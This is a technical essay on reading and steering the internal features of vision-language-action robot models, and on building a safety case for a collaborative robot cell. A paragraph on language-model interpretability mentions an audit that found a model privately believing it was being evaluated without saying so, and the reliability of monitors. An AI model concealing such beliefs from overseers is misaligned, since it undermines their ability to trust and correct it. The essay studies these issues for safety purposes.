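A path projected onto the bench shows the worker that the arm is heading for the glove, but the engineer can't tell from it whether the VLA has mistaken the glove for a metal part. Engineers can test for this from outside the model by masking the image or editing the written reasons. Researchers have also begun to read the numbers a VLA computes between image and action, and to change them to see what the robot does.

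### How to open a VLA

A VLA divides its input into tokens, such as image patches and words. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called the token's activation. In the part of π0.5 that generates actions, each activation has 1,024 numbers. A program can record these activations while the robot works, without affecting its behaviour.

Single numbers can be hard to read because one may respond to several unrelated things. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls a unit in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a few active features, each of which may have a readable meaning. Its encoder gives every feature a strength and sets all but the strongest to zero. Its decoder multiplies each remaining strength by a fixed direction and adds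 up the results:

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $h$ is the recorded activation, $z$ contains the feature strengths and $\hat h$ is the rebuilt activation. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$L = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \lVert h_i - \hat h_i \rVert^2 + \lambda L_{\text{aux}},$$

where $B$ is the number of activations in a batch and the last term revives features that have stopped firing. As *LangFIR* (2026) explains, older SAEs kept the number of active features low by adding a penalty on their strengths.

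Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and an SAE has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). For the activation (1.2, 1.7), the features' strengths are 1.2, 1.7 and 2.08. An SAE limited to one feature keeps the third, the strongest, and rebuilds the activation as (1.25, 1.66). The squared error is 0.0036, less than 0.1% of the activation's squared length.

The SAE doesn't name its features. An engineer has to look at the moments when each one fires. If the third feature fires whenever a metal part is in view, "metal part" is a plausible label. To test it, the engineer multiplies the feature's strength by a factor $\alpha$ and lets the VLA finish its computation from the changed activation

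$$h' = h + (\alpha - 1)\,z_i d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the feature's direction. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 removes the feature and setting it to 2 doubles it. In the example, 0.5 changes the activation to (0.58, 0.87). If the label is right and the VLA uses the feature to find its target, the arm should now be less drawn to the part.

### Steering speed and height through neurons

Training an SAE takes a lot of data. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using the VLA's own neurons. Each neuron in a feed-forward layer adds a fixed vector to the activation, scaled by how active the neuron is. Because a VLA inherits a vocabulary from a language model, a program can list the words each vector makes more likely. The researchers selected groups of neurons whose lists contained words such as "slow" or "fast" and set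 their activity to a fixed value.

In simulation, OpenVLA's gripper moved on average 28% farther when steered with "fast" neurons than with "slow" ones, although some settings had almost no effect. This test covered ten long LIBERO tasks, with 10 runs per task for each setting. A second test used π0-FAST, a token-by-token version of π0, on a real UR5 arm with 10 runs per condition. The "low" neurons produced the lowest paths and the "slow" neurons the smallest movements, but "high" and "fast" made little difference. Adding the same words to the instruction had a weaker effect than steering.

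In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unsteered commands while the program recorded what the steered model would have done. The test therefore doesn't show that the robot could complete the task when steered to move slowly. The researchers had also fine-tuned the model on demonstrations that deliberately varied in height and speed, so steering may work less well on a VLA fine-tuned on similar demonstrations that lack this variation. An integrator who needs a slower arm can set a speed limit in the safety controller, which doesn't rely on interpreting the model's neurons correctly.

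### Replacing one task's activity with another's

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, compared five VLAs and one model without language in more than 420,000 runs, nearly all simulated. In one experiment, they recorded a VLA's activations during one task and wrote them into the same model during another. π0.5 then followed the recorded task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. The figures were 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5, excluding moments when the movement resembled both tasks about equally.

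With the recorded activity, π0.5 on a real UR10e arm carried out the recorded task instead of the requested one in all 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. Without it, the model never did so in 49 runs. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 cm, the arm still closed its gripper at the old position in all 50 runs.

Grant and colleagues conclude that the VLA's activity encodes a motor program tied to positions in the workspace. The experiment's design partly guarantees this result, because they overwrote the last two of the action generator's 18 layers, which left the VLA little computation to account for the new scene. Without the recorded activity, the arm went to the displaced object. The late layers therefore seem to represent where the arm should go, but this doesn't show that the VLA normally ignores where objects are. At the packing bench, activity in the late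 layers might reveal that the arm was heading for the glove's position without revealing why.

The researchers also trained more than 520 SAEs and removed single features. Removal had no effect in 28% to 92% of concept-task combinations, depending on the model. But in most layers of the action generators in π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, at least 40% of removals lowered the success rate by 50 percentage points or more. The effects vary so widely that a feature's label doesn't show how much the robot depends on it.

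Results also depend on whether the SAE is trained on separate or averaged tokens. π0.5 has 50 action tokens, and averaging them mixes signals for approaching an object with signals for grasping it. When run on the SAE's rebuilt activations, π0.5 completed 81% of tasks with separate tokens and 3% with averaged ones. With averaging, OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with continuous actions, fell from 80% to 7%, SmolVLA hardly changed, and X-VLA improved from 51% to 80%. Processing each token separately is therefore a sensible default, but not a rule for every VLA.

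### Tying features to events in the task

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used the robot's movement to label features, which avoided inspecting thousands of them by hand. They recorded 50 simulated runs of each LIBERO task with OpenVLA and π0.5. A program approximated the gripper's path with as few straight lines as possible and marked the points where the lines met. It then grouped similar points into events, such as a grasp or a release, and ranked features by how sharply their activity changed at those events.

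The researchers then removed highly ranked features one at a time. The table shows the share of tasks completed. For the two parts of π0.5, it gives the range across four layers.

| Part of the VLA | No feature removed | Event-related feature removed | Random feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, vision and language | 97% | 94–96% | 96% |
| π0.5, action generator | 96% | 0–15% | 73–96% |

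The event ranking identified influential features in OpenVLA. In π0.5's action generator, removing features chosen only for being very active did as much damage as removing those the ranking picked. In both models, removing a feature selected for one task harmed other tasks almost as much. A feature that fires when the gripper closes may therefore be part of a computation that many movements need, and "gripper closing" would then be a misleading label.

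Smaller changes did less harm. Increasing one feature by half made π0.5 lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher in one task, and changing another added 7.2 cm in a second task. The robot completed all 30 trials of the first task and all 20 of the second. One of the two features came from the random sample, so the event ranking wasn't necessary to find it.

Jin and colleagues ran π0.5 on a real Mobile ALOHA robot and told it to approach red or yellow chips. Changing features altered how close the gripper came to the right chips, but didn't reliably control which colour the robot approached. They limited the size of the changes because a poorly chosen one could cause large movements and endanger people nearby. In simulation, success went from almost zero to normal over a narrow range of $\alpha$, so a small mistake in setting it could greatly change the success rate.

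### Features with several dimensions

A gripper's opening varies continuously, but an SAE feature has only one fixed direction. If the activations follow a curve as the gripper opens, the SAE may need several features, each covering part of the curve. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) gives each feature a block of coordinates that switch on and off together:

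$$\hat h = \sum_g z_g D_g.$$

Here $z_g$ is a short vector, usually of three numbers, and $D_g$ contains one direction for each number. The magnitude of $z_g$ shows how strongly the feature is present, and its direction can show how far the gripper is open. If each $z_g$ has only one number, this is an ordinary SAE.

The research team learned both block features and ordinary SAE features from about 52 million activations, recorded over 45,344 robot episodes. They then told a robot to put one object in a basket and tried to redirect it to another object by changing two or three features at the word for the first. In 60 trials with block features, the robot went for the second object every time and placed it in the basket 56 times. In 60 trials with SAE features, it went for the second object 53 times and placed it in the basket 45 times. However, in a separate test of predicted movements,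 SAE features worked better when the researchers edited the representation of the image.

The same paper used a feature to trace a behaviour to its training data. The feature, a block in π0.5, became active when the robot recovered from a failed grasp. The researchers found the moments in DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations, when this feature was active. They then fine-tuned π0.5 without learning from the actions at those moments, which made up 1.38% of the training tokens.

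To test the result, the researchers closed the gripper by hand just before a grasp and timed how long the robot took to reopen it. The average rose from 3.1 to 12.9 seconds in the paper's table, but from 1.9 to 14.3 seconds in its text. In 20 ordinary trials, the changed policy completed every task and the original completed 18. A factory that tested only ordinary tasks would therefore have missed that the robot recovered much more slowly.

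An engineer could use the method to investigate why the arm heads for the grey glove. If a feature activates whenever this happens, the engineer can find the demonstrations that activate the same feature and retrain the VLA without them. This is probably a better use of features than steering the arm during production, because the engineer can test the retrained VLA before anyone works beside it.

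### What the VLA knows and what it uses

Grant and colleagues also ran VLAs without an instruction. The effect depended largely on whether the scene made the task obvious:

| VLA and LIBERO tasks | Correct instruction | No instruction |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, Object | 91.0% | 31.6% |
| π0.5, Goal | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Object | 100% | 96.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 98.0% | 12.0% |

The Goal tasks are visually ambiguous, so the VLA needs the instruction to identify the task. The Object scenes contain more visual clues about the task, and OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed the instruction there, but SmolVLA completed none of the Object tasks without it.

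When instructed not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 episodes. Yet a simple classifier reading each VLA's late layers could identify the type of instruction more than 99% of the time. Information can be present in a VLA's activations without guiding the robot as intended. An instruction such as "pack the part but don't touch the glove" is therefore not a safeguard, even if an engineer can find the word "don't" in the activations.

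In the redirection trials, changing a few features at one word was enough to send the robot to another object, so language can still determine the target. This fits the finding by Shi and colleagues that π0.5 takes in its instruction before it starts generating actions.

### A feature for a person nearby

None of the four studies reports testing a feature for a nearby person. The concepts Grant and colleagues found concern motion, objects and space. Jin and colleagues label some events "contact", meaning that the gripper touches an object. They leave signals based on force and physical contact to future work, and note that their method can miss an object that slips without changing the gripper's path. For the same reason, it could miss a robot arm pressing lightly on someone's hand.

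LIBERO's scenes contain no people, so an SAE trained on LIBERO runs has no examples to learn a feature for human hands from. To look for one, an engineer could record a VLA's activity in pairs of scenes that differ only in whether a hand is on the bench. A candidate feature should fire for bare and gloved hands in different positions, including the hands of people not in the original recordings. The engineer could then suppress the feature and see whether the arm comes closer to a dummy hand.

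Even if the test succeeded, a stop triggered by this feature would be a learned safety function and would have to meet the same requirements as a separate hand detector. It would also be harder to certify than the detector, because retraining the VLA could change the feature.

### What a list of features leaves out

An SAE's reconstruction error doesn't show how much of the robot's behaviour the features explain. Jin and colleagues replaced activations with the SAE's rebuilt versions and ran the robot again:

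| Layer | Variance explained | Tasks completed normally | Tasks completed with rebuilt activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 action generator, layer 11 | 98.4% | 96.4% | 95.8% |

OpenVLA chooses each part of an action from 256 intervals, so a small error can change the chosen interval. The error then affects later movements, and the arm often stalls. π0.5 outputs continuous actions and tolerates such errors much better. But its success rate reflects performance only on ordinary tasks, so what the SAE leaves out could still matter in a rare situation.

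The training loss barely penalizes an SAE for failing to represent rare things. Suppose a hand appears in one of every 1,000 recorded activations and accounts for 5% of the variance in those activations. Leaving out the hand would lose only 0.005% of the total variance. An SAE that explained 99.9% of the total could miss the hand and 19 other concepts that each account for as much variance.

Failing to find a feature proves very little. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on language models, cautions that SAE features aren't guaranteed to form an exhaustive list. A concept may also be missing from the recordings or spread over several features, none of which has an obvious label. Even if an engineer finds no feature that represents gloves as metal parts, the arm may still reach for a glove. If removing a feature has no effect, that doesn't prove much either, because other features may carry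 the same information.

#### Labels after retraining

Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily erase a VLA's concepts. Häon and colleagues compared π0-FAST before and after fine-tuning on DROID and found that action tokens changed the most, while ordinary words changed only modestly. But they also found that a neuron's vector can change meaning between models and tasks. For example, a group of neurons labelled "slow" may make the arm move carefully in one setting and get stuck in another.

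SAEs are often even more specific. Jin and colleagues trained separate SAEs for each layer and group of tasks, and new ones for the real robot. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) trained a separate SAE for each task in its comparison with SAE steering. An integrator who changed the gripper or retrained the VLA would have to check the old labels before relying on them, and might have to train a new SAE.

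*Beyond Task Success* (2026) describes a study in which researchers inspected a sample of features by hand, then trained a classifier to label the rest from statistics such as how often and how strongly each feature fired. This makes it possible to compare many models, but the classifier's labels are predictions, so a certifier would need to know its error rate before accepting any one of them.

### Evidence from language models

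Researchers have studied the internal features of language models for longer than those of VLAs. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, but the team's tools for translating internal activity into text are more promising. These tools support monitors that Anthropic already uses, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind.

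Lindsey's reasons for the change of priorities are partly specific to current language models, such as the concern that more of their thinking takes place without appearing in their written reasoning, so the change doesn't settle whether SAEs are useful in robots. But the robot studies have far less evidence behind them than the language-model work. If Anthropic doesn't rely mainly on such tools to monitor its own models, an integrator has little basis for relying on feature labels to prevent injuries.

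Cammarata is more optimistic and argues, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons in modern networks are readable without an SAE. If this is right, the neuron-based approach of Häon and colleagues could become more useful, and engineers could avoid the errors that an SAE adds. They would still have to show that a neuron labelled "hand" fires for every hand and that the arm responds to it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of features with text. One language model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The researchers trained both to make the rebuilt version as accurate as possible. The descriptions helped them audit Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, in part by revealing cases in which the model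 believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. An engineer who adapted the technique to a VLA would have to do the same, for example by checking whether the description changes along with the movement when the worker wears orange gloves.

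## Building the safety case for one robot cell

An integrator may have a certified scanner, a failure detector and a list of labelled features and still be unable to explain why the robot cell is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Regulators set the goals and left operators to show how they met them, which suits technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. EU machinery law requires a risk assessment and technical documentation instead, but an integrator can use much of the same material for these and a safety case.

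A safety case consists of claims, arguments, evidence and context. One claim might be that the arm slows down before anyone can reach it, and the evidence would include measurements of its braking. The argument is the reason the measurements support the claim, for example that nobody can walk through the scanner's field before the arm has slowed. The context is the conditions under which this holds, such as handling parts of up to 0.3 kg. Engineers often draw the whole case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which Kelly developed in 1998. As *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) explains, they start with a broad claim and divide it into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly.

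Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. The review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft also highlighted the risk that a safety case becomes a paper exercise. Alexander (2026), in *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens*, argues that the value of a hazard analysis is the insight engineers gain while doing it, and that nobody can judge that insight from the finished document. An integrator who has a language model write the hazard table may therefore get a convincing document without learning much about the cell.

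### AMLAS and its limits for a VLA

AMLAS is the University of York's method for building the part of a safety case that covers a machine-learned component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. Decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet.
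2. Turn them into requirements that engineers can measure.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model.
5. Verify it independently of the people who developed it.
6. Install it and test the complete system.

Each AMLAS stage produces evidence and a piece of the argument. For a pedestrian detector, the requirement to "identify pedestrians in their correct position" might become a rule that the box drawn around a pedestrian is at most 10% too large in any dimension. The full process yields 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an emergency braking system. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) reports uses of AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace.

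AMLAS would suit a learned hand detector well, but it doesn't suit a VLA. Hawkins and colleagues concentrate on models trained once on labelled examples, mostly classifiers. Nobody can write a rule like the 10% one for every movement a VLA might make, and the factory usually can't inspect the data used to pretrain the network. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to models that learn by trial and error, but solves neither problem. Habli and colleagues use separate arguments for single-purpose and general-purpose models, and a fine-tuned VLA belongs partly to both groups. Feakins, Habli and Morgan warn in *What's Your Context* (2025) that the complexity of general-purpose AI can exceed what established methods were designed for.

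Hawkins and colleagues allow a learned component to have less demanding safety requirements if conventional components provide redundancy. An integrator can take this to its limit by giving the VLA no safety requirements. Little then remains to be done in Stages 2 to 5, and the case depends mainly on the design of the cell. York also has a method for whole systems, SACE, which has eight stages and sits above AMLAS, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*.

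### The cell and its stated use

The following cell is a made-up example. A UR10e arm driven by a VLA stands behind a bench and hands parts to a worker on the other side. The worker presses one of six buttons, each of which sends the VLA a fixed sentence such as "hand over the small bracket". The arm takes the part from a low tray and holds it just above the bench until the worker takes it. A transparent screen separates the worker from the arm, with a 30 cm gap at the bottom for the worker's hands.

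The safety case holds only within these limits:

- The tray contains six kinds of blunt part, each weighing at most 0.3 kg and at room temperature.
- One trained adult works at the bench, and other people may walk past.
- The gripper stays behind the screen and no more than 15 cm above the bench.
- The arm moves at up to 1.0 m/s when nobody is near and at up to 0.15 m/s otherwise.

Because the buttons limit the worker to six fixed sentences, the integrator can check each one in advance and doesn't have to show that the robot would handle any typed instruction correctly, which would be hard to support. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers cars that take spoken or written instructions. It provides one reusable argument that the car rejects dangerous instructions and another that it accepts safe ones, and divides both by situation, such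 as overtaking or reversing. Both are necessary because a car could avoid all dangerous instructions by refusing to drive at all. The paper applies the arguments to SimLingo, a driving system that runs in a simulator. An integrator who let the worker type any sentence would need evidence for both claims.

### Six hazards and their safeguards

In *Collaborative AI Needs Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks*, Adigun, Camilli and colleagues (2021) build a separate argument for each risky situation in a collaborative application. They vary conditions such as lighting in a simulator to search for cases in which the robot comes too close to a person. This method is useful when a learned component has to detect people. In the invented cell, the engineer can assume that the VLA may send any command at any time and ask what the arm could do to someone.

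| Hazard | Safety function | Required level | Mechanism | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast arm hits a hand | Slow the arm before anyone can reach it | PL d | Laser scanner, safety controller and drives | PFH_D calculation, braking measurements |
| Slow arm traps a hand | Limit speed and force | PL d | The arm's built-in safety functions | Maker's certificate, force and pressure measurements |
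| Arm hits the worker's head or chest | Keep the arm behind the screen | PL d | Position limit, backed up by the screen | Maker's certificate, tests at the limit |
| Gripper crushes a finger | None | None | Gripper too weak to exceed the contact limits | Force and pressure measurements |
| Part falls on a hand | Limit the gripper's height | PL c | Position limit | Tests at the limit, drop tests |
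| Arm restarts while the worker clears a jam | Block movement until someone presses reset | PL d | Safety controller, reset button out of reach of the jam | Circuit check, function tests |

The falling part has a lower required level because the injury would be slight, although the worker is often exposed and may not be able to react in time.

The components from the packing example would give the first safety function a PFH_D of $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$, within the range for PL d. The scanner's field extends 1.48 m beyond the space the arm may enter, the distance the separation formula gave for an arm moving at 1.0 m/s. While the worker is at the bench, the arm takes four seconds to carry a part 60 cm, which is acceptable if the worker needs a part every half minute. An integrator who wanted a faster arm near the worker could add SARA shield, but the safety case would then depend on safety-rated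 tracking of the worker's hands.

The speed limit for trapping has to include the part. With 0.3 kg in the gripper, the effective mass of the arm rises from 10.87 to 11.17 kg, and the force formula allows

$$v_{\max} = \frac{140}{\sqrt{11.17 \times 75{,}000}} \approx 0.153 \text{ m/s}.$$

The engineer still has to measure the force, both on the bench and at the lower edge of the screen, where the arm could also trap a hand.

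All these safety functions also depend on the VLA being unable to change or disable them. The engineer can support this claim with wiring diagrams, network settings and a check that only authorised staff can change the safety controller's limits. A more direct test is to replace the VLA with a program written to cause harm. The program sends the arm towards a dummy hand at full speed, pushes it against the screen and commands a restart after every stop. If the safety functions still work, this is better evidence than weeks of watching the VLA behave well, and it doesn't depend on which version of the VLA the factory installs.

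### The dropped part and the badly turned tool

A 0.3 kg part that falls 15 cm has 0.44 joules (J) of energy when it lands. This is just below SARA shield's 0.49 J limit for blunt contact with a hand, though it is only a rough guide for falling objects. The European Union requires that a held part can't fall even if the power fails, so the gripper needs a spring that keeps it closed. A raised edge stops parts from rolling off the bench onto the worker's feet.

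The VLA could also let go of a part while the arm is moving fast. A part released at 1.0 m/s from 15 cm above a 90 cm bench would land about 46 cm away. The arm can move this fast only when nobody is within 1.48 m, so the scanner also protects people from a thrown part, unless the part bounces or rolls a long way.

No safety function in the table would detect a screwdriver pointing at the worker's hand. The simplest solution is to leave tools off the list and hang the screwdriver next to the worker. If the factory wants the arm to hand it over, a rigid cap can cover the tip until the worker removes it. Relying on the VLA to turn the tip away would give the VLA a safety function.

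Keeping sharp fixtures off the bench reduces the harm if an unexpected movement makes the worker jerk a hand away.

### How much each kind of evidence can support

The safety case can claim risk reduction from the scanner chain because its components have known failure rates, the engineer has measured how it performs, and the VLA can't override it. The case could also claim risk reduction from a verified stop like SARA shield's if the stop's sensors and computer met the required level.

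The safety case can use Rashid's proofs as evidence that the monitor's logic is correct. The proofs don't cover the monitor's distance limits, so the case needs a separate claim that those limits are right, supported by measurements.

A monitor that watches the VLA for signs of failure can reduce how often the arm touches the worker and has to stop. This saves time and wear, but the effect on safety is smaller than it seems. Suppose the factory tests the force limit once a day and the test finds every fault. If the force limit fails at a random time during the day, the next contact before the test could injure someone. With an average of $r$ contacts a day, the share of failures that lead to such a contact is

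$$1 - \frac{1 - e^{-r}}{r}.$$

The share is 94% at one contact an hour over a 16-hour day. A monitor that reduced contacts to one a day would lower the share to 37%, so cutting contacts by 94% would prevent only 61% of the dangerous ones. At one contact every 100 days, the share would be 0.5%.

To claim credit for that last figure, an integrator would have to demonstrate the contact rate. At 95% confidence, this takes about 4,800 hours without a contact, with workers reaching in as often as they normally do. Ten cells could collect this in under two months, so it is far more realistic than demonstrating PL d, but every retraining would restart the count. Until the integrator has this data, the monitor belongs in the safety case only as a way to reduce stops. Even then it needs a low false-alarm rate, and in the earlier example only one alarm in 22 was real.

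Explanations help engineers find hazards, diagnose faults and investigate accidents. If a saliency map suggests that the VLA mistakes grey gloves for metal parts, the engineer can add "arm follows the worker's hand" to the hazard list and check that the safeguards cover it. Adigun and colleagues suggest using explanations of a perception error to retrain the model or to restrict the robot's surroundings. In AMLAS, the suspected glove error would go into the erroneous behaviour log, a list of the model's expected mistakes that engineers use to plan how the system should respond. But a saliency map doesn't show how often the error happens, so it can't provide a failure rate.

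#### The case for giving explanations more weight

Defenders of explanations can reply that ISO 13849-1 doesn't require a failure rate for ordinary software either; it relies on methods such as reviews and tests. Engineers who understand a program can judge how it will behave in untested situations, which test hours can't show. If an engineer traced the glove error to 40 demonstrations, retrained the VLA without them and saw the error disappear, this might be stronger evidence than another thousand hours without incident. *Safety Cases* (2024) also ranks arguments based on a model's externalised reasoning among the best of 16 for advanced AI, judged by practicality, strength and how well they extend to very powerful systems.

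This is a good argument against treating failure rates as the only evidence, but the comparison with software review fails. A reviewer can read every line of a conventional program, and the computer runs those lines. Explanations of a VLA cover only part of its computation. A sparse autoencoder can explain 99.9% of the variance in the model's activations and still miss how the model represents the worker's hand. Written reasons can support a safety claim only if they determine what the robot does, and DeepThinkVLA performed about as well when researchers reversed its stated intentions. None of the 16 arguments in *Safety Cases* gets full marks on all three criteria.

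An explanation can carry more weight if it correctly predicts what the arm will do. Suppose the engineer concludes that the arm follows grey gloves only when no metal part is visible, and writes down in advance where the arm will go in 200 new scenes. If every prediction is correct, the engineer can have 95% confidence that the explanation is wrong in fewer than 1.5% of similar scenes. This evidence could justify giving the worker orange gloves, but it is far too weak for PL d, and most of its strength comes from the 200 tests.

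### Fine-tuning the VLA on new parts

A year later, the factory wants the arm to hand over a 0.1 kg plastic cap and a 1.2 kg steel shaft. Adding either part requires fine-tuning the VLA, which changes its parameters. The table shows how adding each part alone affects the evidence.

| Evidence | Plastic cap | Steel shaft |
|---|---|---|
| PFH_D of the scanner chain | Stands | Stands if the chain stays the same |
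| Braking measurements | Stand | Repeat with the heavier load |
| Test with harmful commands | Stands | Repeat with the heavier load |
| Force and pressure measurements | Repeat for the cap's shape | Repeat at a lower speed |
| Grip and drop tests | Repeat | Repeat after changing the design |
| Contact rate and monitor thresholds | Repeat | Repeat |
| Saliency maps and feature labels | Repeat | Repeat |

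Most of the evidence for the conventional safeguards remains valid after the update because they never depended on the VLA. The engineer only needs to confirm that the safety controller's settings are unchanged. In both cases, the engineer must collect the evidence about the VLA again.

The shaft causes problems unrelated to the neural network. If it fell 15 cm, it would land with 1.8 J, more than three times the limit for a hand. With a friction coefficient of 0.3, a two-fingered gripper must press with at least 19.6 N to hold it. A gripper set to 20 N is ample for the original parts, which need at most 4.9 N, but leaves almost no margin for the shaft. The permitted speed also falls slightly, to 0.147 m/s.

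#### Comparing the old and new models

An integrator may want to argue that the new VLA is at least as safe as the old one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes comparative arguments like this among its main types of argument. Such arguments work better for common events than for rare ones. Suppose the arm touches the worker's hand in 1% of handovers. The factory would need about 43,000 handovers with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.2% at the usual 5% significance level. At two handovers a minute, that is about 360 hours per model. The same approach would not work for injuries that should happen once in centuries.

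Hawkins and colleagues require engineers to repeat the deployment stage for every update. They also suggest a shadow deployment, in which the new model runs in the real environment while a stable system remains in use. In the invented cell, the new VLA could receive live camera images while the old one moves the arm. The engineer could then check whether the new model would have moved the arm toward the worker's hand. But because the new model's commands are not carried out, the camera images never show their results, so the engineer also needs tests in which the new model controls the arm.

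#### When the update is a "substantial modification"

If someone makes a substantial modification to a machine already in service, that person takes on the manufacturer's legal duties, including a new conformity assessment. The old directive gave little guidance on what counted, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*. The Machinery Regulation defines the term more clearly. The change can be physical or digital, but it must meet three conditions:

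- The manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It requires new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the safety control system, or additional measures for stability or mechanical strength.

Fine-tuning on the cap probably isn't a substantial modification, because the existing safeguards still cover every hazard. Fine-tuning on the shaft could be. If the integrator adds a light curtain, connected to the safety controller, that stops the arm whenever a hand is under the shaft, the change meets the last two conditions. If the integrator instead lowers the height limit to 4 cm and fits a stronger gripper that still meets the contact limits, the last condition may not apply, but the risk assessment needs the same care.

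The legal definition of a substantial change is therefore a poor guide to whether the safety case needs more work. A robot with a retrained VLA might touch the worker ten times as often without requiring a new guard. The retraining wouldn't legally be a substantial change, but the evidence about contacts and stress would be out of date.

A manufacturer can plan for updates from the start. The technical documentation for the hypothetical cell could allow new VLA versions for blunt parts of up to 0.3 kg, if the safety settings stay the same and each version passes a fixed set of tests. The plan would then cover a version that handles the cap, but not one that handles the shaft. A factory that built the cell for its own use can write this plan itself.

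### The log an investigator would need

Suppose the arm presses on a worker's hand and the worker reports the injury two days later. An investigator would then have to find out what the VLA commanded, what the arm did and whether the safety functions worked. The machine's legally required logs cover safety software and are meant for the authorities, so the integrator should add a recorder that stores the following data.

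| Data | When to record it | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images as the VLA received them, joint readings and the button pressed | Every action chunk | What information the VLA had |
| Starting noise, sampler settings, model version and action chunk | Every action chunk | Whether the VLA produces the same motion again |
| Commands after any filter, measured joint positions and motor currents | Every control cycle | Whether the arm followed the VLA |
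| Scanner and safety controller states, stops and resets | Every change | Whether the safety functions worked |
| Monitor scores and alarms | Every action chunk | Whether there was a warning |
| Video from a separate overhead camera | Continuously | Where the worker's hands were |
| Software updates and changes to the robot's permission to act | Every change | Who had authorised what |

The last row follows Gill-Lakhowal's recommendation to document what authority the robot had throughout an action. A movement can be safe but unauthorised, for example if an operator had already cancelled the task.

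All the clocks have to be synchronized. If the camera's clock is a tenth of a second behind the safety controller's, an arm moving at 1.0 m/s will appear 10 cm from its actual position.

Storage isn't a serious obstacle. An uncompressed image of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 150 kilobytes. Saving an image from each of two cameras for every action chunk, at two chunks a second, takes 2.2 gigabytes an hour, or 8.7 terabytes in a year of 4,000 hours. The overhead video needs more space, but the recorder can compress it because the VLA doesn't use it.

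*Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) proposes an "ethical black box" for all robots, modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It would store time-stamped sensor inputs, motor outputs and internal states in a rugged unit, and overwrite the oldest data when full. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) presents a draft open standard for such a recorder. Flight recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data and car recorders may keep only 30 seconds, so neither would be enough for an injury reported two days later. Keeping everything for 30 days and locking the relevant data after any reported contact would be more suitable. Since the video shows a person at work all day, the factory should also agree with its workers on who may watch it and for what purpose.

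With these records, the investigator can first check that the stored inputs and noise reproduce the motion, then run the VLA on the same inputs with 1,000 new noise samples. If 300 of the resulting motions move toward the worker's hand, the VLA makes this error often in that situation, and changing the glove in the image may reveal why. If only one does, the accident came from a rare noise sample that ordinary testing would probably have missed.
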